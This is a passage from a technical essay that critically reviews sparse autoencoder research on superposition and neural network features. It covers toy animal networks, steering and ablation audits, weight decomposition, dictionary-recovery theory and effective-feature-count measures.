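Several commenters replied that this network does not represent "elephant" separately from its attributes. If "elephant" is just a list of attributes, the attributes are the basic units and a dictionary should contain only those. They argued that "elephant" would need its own label direction to count as a feature, so that the network could distinguish a small, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes.

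One proposed test is to consider what would happen if further training taught the network a new attribute, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name. The old circuits would still respond to the old list of attributes, while new circuits would respond to a longer one. If the network used a separate label, the old and new circuits would have something in common that we could reasonably call "elephant".

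Bushnaq replied that even if people call the attributes basic, some combinations of them remain special because particular circuits read those combinations. Describing an elephant circuit by the fifty attributes makes it very hard to understand. The same reasoning would make neurons the basic units, since every direction is a combination of neurons, and describing networks neuron by neuron has had limited success. Bushnaq also pointed out that the network can represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the "elephant" direction, with interference of around 0.14. Further training can also shift a feature's direction in an ordinary network and leave older circuits reading the old one, so the Scrabble test doesn't distinguish this example from ordinary networks.

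Bushnaq then offered a version in which the animals occupy 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 in which each animal has a random direction. This seems to give the commenters the labels they asked for. A dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes reproduces every animal exactly. If the fact-storing circuits read only the labels, this dictionary has the right value for every circuit, up to scale, which solves the original problem. But Bushnaq assumes the circuits read the animal's whole vector, in which case the problem remains.

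The activations are the same in both cases, so analyzing them alone can't show which features the network uses. Choosing the sparser dictionary would also give the wrong one in the first case. If each animal always has the same attributes, 1,000 atoms for whole animals fit the activations with one active at a time, while the dictionary of labels and attributes needs more atoms, with up to 51 active. So part of the dispute is about what to call "basic", but the rest is a factual question about which directions the circuits read.

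### Sparse data or a sparse network?

Bushnaq also imagines a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out what the user wants and summarise it in fifty variables, such as furriness and size. The next thirty layers use only those variables to draw the picture. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find atoms for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". A researcher might conclude that the network was packing a huge number of animals into a small space, even though the drawing layers use only the fifty variables.

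Bushnaq thinks this is likely to be common, because sparse variables are often bad for computation. Temperature and volume are useful in physics partly because any value of one can occur with any value of the other, so two numbers can describe many situations. Sparse features carry overlapping information. For example, if "giraffe" is active, "elephant" probably isn't. A network that must handle many situations can therefore benefit from compressing sparse features of the world into a few variables that are active most of the time. An SAE could then recover the sparse features from those variables, even though the network's later computations don't use those features.

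Mendel's space of meanings, from *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, leads to a similar argument. An SAE could succeed there just by finding the clusters of boats and blue things, whether or not the network computes with them. Mendel adds that text contains far more structure than current models use, so an interpretability method may find structure that the model doesn't use. Mendel therefore wants researchers to search only for features the network could compute with.

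Uniqueness doesn't refute this argument. If the clusters come from the world, separately trained SAEs should find the same ones, even when trained on different networks.

Mendel also suggests judging an explanation of an activation space by whether someone could build a working substitute from it. Suppose we keep every code but replace the atoms with random, nearly orthogonal directions. The same features are active on the same inputs, and their codes can still be unique. But the days of the week no longer lie in order around a circle, and later layers may depend on that order. Copying the original atoms exactly would preserve it, but a large matrix of numbers that nobody understands is a poor explanation.

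One commenter defended SAEs on the grounds that the drawing network performs a single task, while a language model performs a huge number, but only about one at a time. Even if each task has its own dense set of variables, those variables are sparse across tasks, so a dictionary of limited size may have to use them as its atoms. If there are 500 tasks with 50 variables each, the dictionary needs 25,000 atoms, with 50 active at a time. It would need 500,000 to give each task 1,000 specific atoms, like the ones for animals.

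This is a good reason to expect sparsity in language models, but it makes a unique code harder to get. If all fifty variables are active whenever their task is, they always occur together, so we can identify their subspace from the data but not the variables within it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has developed a method for finding subspaces instead of single directions, and reports that most concepts in the vision models it studied are multidimensional.

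### Intervening on atoms

Researchers can test whether a network uses an atom by changing the atom's coefficient and observing the effect on the output. Setting the coefficient to zero is called ablation, and raising it is called steering. These tests don't require the atom to have a meaning people can recognise. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats the existence of such a meaning as a separate assumption that is hard to state precisely.

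In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda used atoms to steer GPT-2 XL. A single atom for anger worked better than an existing "anger vector" that others had built without an SAE. For weddings, combining the obviously relevant atoms worked notably worse than the existing wedding vector, but removing irrelevant atoms from that vector improved it.

Successful steering shows only that a direction affects the output. If a circuit reads x by taking its dot product with r, adding αd to x changes what the circuit receives by α(r·d). This change is zero only if d is at right angles to r, so nearly every direction has some effect on nearly every circuit, and a useful test has to measure how specific the effect is. In Bushnaq's first network, for example, steering with "elephant" also changes the size reading, and steering with "size" changes the elephant reading.

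*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests whether SAE atoms matched to features affect the output of a toy network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal trained a good SAE with four active atoms and a deliberately poor one with thirteen, then matched each feature to the atom with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. To test a match, Bal activated only that feature, ablated the atom, and divided the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. The median ratio was about 169 for the good SAE but zero for the poor one, because 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matched atoms never activated when their feature was present.

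According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed a standard test of recovery, a cosine of at least 0.9, were "causally inert" in this sense. But the 77% is 17 of 22 matches, and those 22 include some that failed the test. When Bal retrained the SAEs with stricter controls on randomness, 18 of the poor SAE's matches passed and three of those were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and two were inert, both with cosines above 0.999.

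The two inert matches in the good SAE come from features that point in opposite directions, like the pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. In each pair, both features had the same best-matching atom, with opposite signs. The encoder's ReLU blocks negative values, so the atom activates for only one of them. Ablating the atom doesn't affect the other feature, but steering it with a negative coefficient changes that feature very specifically, with ratios of 310 and 203, so an atom can be good for controlling a feature it doesn't detect.

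Bal attributes this to the SAE learning only one atom for each pair of opposite directions, but the matching rule is a more likely cause. A rule that ignores signs would overlook an atom pointing the right way whenever the opposite atom had a slightly higher absolute cosine. If the directions have length about 1, two features that no atom could reproduce would add about 0.033 to the reconstruction loss. Bal reports a loss of about 0.011 for SAEs with these settings, so other atoms very probably reproduce them. The audit gives good reason not to rely on cosines, but it is weaker evidence that good SAEs miss features.

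Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, with hand-written examples of each. Only seven concepts had a matching atom, even at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven was inert. The median ablation ratio was 1.6, where 1 means that the intended concept changed no more than the others. This figure is very uncertain because it rests on seven atoms and the concept directions were rough estimates, but it is far below the 169 in the toy network.

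Bushnaq's drawing network suggests a more informative kind of intervention. If we set its fifty variables to values that suit a unicorn, it will draw a unicorn, even if no training picture contained one. A dictionary of known animals gives us no reason to expect that. Two dictionaries that fit the same data can lead to different predictions about activations that never occur in the data, and a researcher can create those activations deliberately. However, very unusual activations may make the network behave in ways that tell us little about its normal operation.

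### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Bushnaq proposes starting with the circuits. If we could split a network's weights into separate simple computations, the features would be the directions that each one reads and writes. In the example with 1,000 animals, this would find both the animals and the attributes, since circuits read both. In the later layers of the drawing network, it would find only the attributes, since nothing there reads "giraffe".

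To see what this involves, take a single weight matrix W and write it as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_pv_pᵀ.

Each part reads x along one direction vᵢ and writes the result along another direction uᵢ. Decomposing W has an advantage over decomposing activations because W is part of the network's computation, not just a record of its results.

But it has the same problem with uniqueness. If U has the uᵢ as columns and V has the vᵢ as columns, then W = UVᵀ, and for any invertible p by p matrix M

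W = (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ).

Choosing between these infinitely many splits requires a further criterion, as sparsity provides for activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method Bushnaq has worked on, is meant to split the weights into parts that add up to the original weights, are each as simple as possible, and are needed on as few inputs as possible. An objector could still ask how many parts there may be, how large an error is acceptable, and whether another set would do as well. The same questions have been raised about atoms, but the answers for these parts would at least be about what the network does.

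### A theory that predicts which atoms reappear

Another way to give the feature claim more content is to derive falsifiable predictions from it. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem assumes that one dictionary of M atoms, with at most K active, exactly reproduces a model's representation of every text. From the same assumption, they also prove what they call the recovery principle, which covers SAEs too small to contain every atom.

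Suppose atom i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom outside the m most common. The theorem says that a dictionary of m atoms closely recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The dictionary must have the right number of active atoms and an error within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The data also have to be varied enough. In particular, every atom must sometimes occur without any given other atom.

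This leads to three predictions. Many atoms in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different texts should share atoms that are common in both, and large enough SAEs should recover both general and specific features. Tests of all three used embeddings from two models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B.

About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every one of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. Principal components fitted to the same collections usually shared none, and never more than 15%. The earlier results on prefixes, places and species also supported the third prediction.

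The team also suggests why some general features vanish in medium-sized SAEs and return in larger ones. Suppose the true atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one atom learns a mixture that is active for every pet. With two atoms, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no atom is active for all pets. With three, it can learn all the true atoms. In the case they examined most closely, words beginning with "a", the general feature no longer vanished when they gave the smaller SAEs the same number of active atoms, k, as the largest ones. Too small a k may therefore cause much of the splitting that has been attributed to dictionary size.

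These results are encouraging for the view that SAEs find something stable. It is less clear how much they test the theory, because the theorem guarantees so little. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). For m = 4,096 and α = 1.5, that is 16 times an unknown constant. The experiments found nearly 3,000 persistent atoms. Far fewer would also have been consistent with the theory, and a researcher who found almost none could still have blamed the constant, the choice of k or the size of the SAEs.

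A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient standard for a match. In one SAE with 2,048 atoms, an atom for words beginning with "ab" was a mixture, with a weight of 0.85 on the corresponding atom from the largest SAE and 0.36 on the one for words beginning with "a". This mixed atom would easily count as a match for the unmixed one.

The data-versus-model argument applies here too. Sparse patterns in the texts themselves would reappear across SAE sizes and across collections of text. Peng and colleagues have some evidence against a crude version of this argument. When they grouped the same embeddings into more and more clusters, the clusters only got smaller, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many general atoms while adding specific ones. SAEs therefore aren't simply clustering the embeddings. But a text embedding is the final output of its model, so there are no later layers whose circuits could use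 the atoms. Testing the theory on a language model's internal activations, which the team names as the next step, would allow interventions.

### A network without superposition?

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for superposition in small transformers that forecast time series such as weather and electricity use. The study trained SAEs on a layer with 32 to 256 dimensions, using dictionaries half as large as the layer, equally large and four times as large. It defined three signs of strong superposition:

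- Replacing the activations with SAE reconstructions should harm the forecasts much less when the dictionary is larger.
- The largest dictionary should use many of its extra atoms.
- Strengthening individual atoms should noticeably change the forecasts.

The first sign was clearly absent. On average, forecast error differed by only about 0.2% between the smallest and largest dictionaries. This is fairly good evidence that the networks don't need more features than dimensions, since a dictionary with half as many atoms as dimensions preserved nearly everything the forecasts depended on.

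The second sign was mostly present, although Yıldırım writes in the abstract that large portions of the bigger dictionaries stayed inactive. That happened only for three of the four forecast lengths on road traffic data. In the other 29 of the 32 cases, at most 7% of atoms were inactive. Yıldırım argues that the extra atoms improve the reconstruction without improving the forecasts, so their activity doesn't indicate superposition. That may be right, but then the second sign couldn't have been evidence for superposition by itself.

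In the third test, Yıldırım multiplied the strength of each of the ten most active atoms by five, which changed the forecasts by about 0.03 on average. Yıldırım calls this minimal. But on the shortest weather forecasts the change was 0.029, about 15% of the forecasts' average error of 0.199, so the effect wasn't negligible everywhere.

All three signs depend on the SAE as well as the network. Yıldırım checked other sparsity penalties and reported how many atoms were active, but not how well the forecasts held up, and accepts that a different SAE might find stronger sparse structure. The existence claim still seems to hold in these networks, because the largest dictionaries were overcomplete, had only about one to ten active atoms on average, and reconstructed the activations better than the small ones did. Yıldırım's conclusion therefore makes sense only as a denial of the feature claim,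 and on that reading the superposition hypothesis does rule something out.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed measuring superposition as a matter of degree. They train an SAE and calculate each atom's share pᵢ of the total activity, adding up its coefficients over many inputs. The effective number of features is

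F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

H is the entropy of the shares. If 100 atoms are equally active, F is 100. If four atoms have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, F is about 3.4, because the rarer atoms count for less. The measure of superposition is F/n. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than dimensions.

In toy networks with 20 features and five neurons, the measure's values from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' own weights. The measure can also indicate that a network doesn't use superposition. In small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, Bereska and colleagues forced the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. F/n rose to about 1 and stopped there, and with further compression the networks started to fail. The researchers suggest that these tasks use the same variables on almost every input, so the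 features aren't sparse enough for superposition.

They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but entropy doesn't establish that. The three atoms at 120° have F = 3 if they are equally active, but two neurons are enough to recover their exact strengths if only one atom is active at a time. It's safer to read F as an effective number of atoms in a particular dictionary.

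The effective feature count, F, depends heavily on the choice of dictionary. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as dictionaries grew if the sparsity penalty was at least 0.1, but kept growing at 0.01. For one layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues report about 5,600 effective features in one place (11 per dimension) and 10,000 in another (20 per dimension). They recommend using F to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal count of features.

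F/n depends on the choice of dictionary even when the fit is perfect. For the layer with 100 on-off features in 100 dimensions, F/n is 1 with the true dictionary, about 50 with the pair atoms if the codes use them equally, and about 39,000 with the sets of four. For Bushnaq's animals, it is 20 with the animal dictionary if all the animals are equally common, and at most 1 with the attributes. We can therefore treat a high value as evidence for the feature claim only if we already know which dictionary the network uses.
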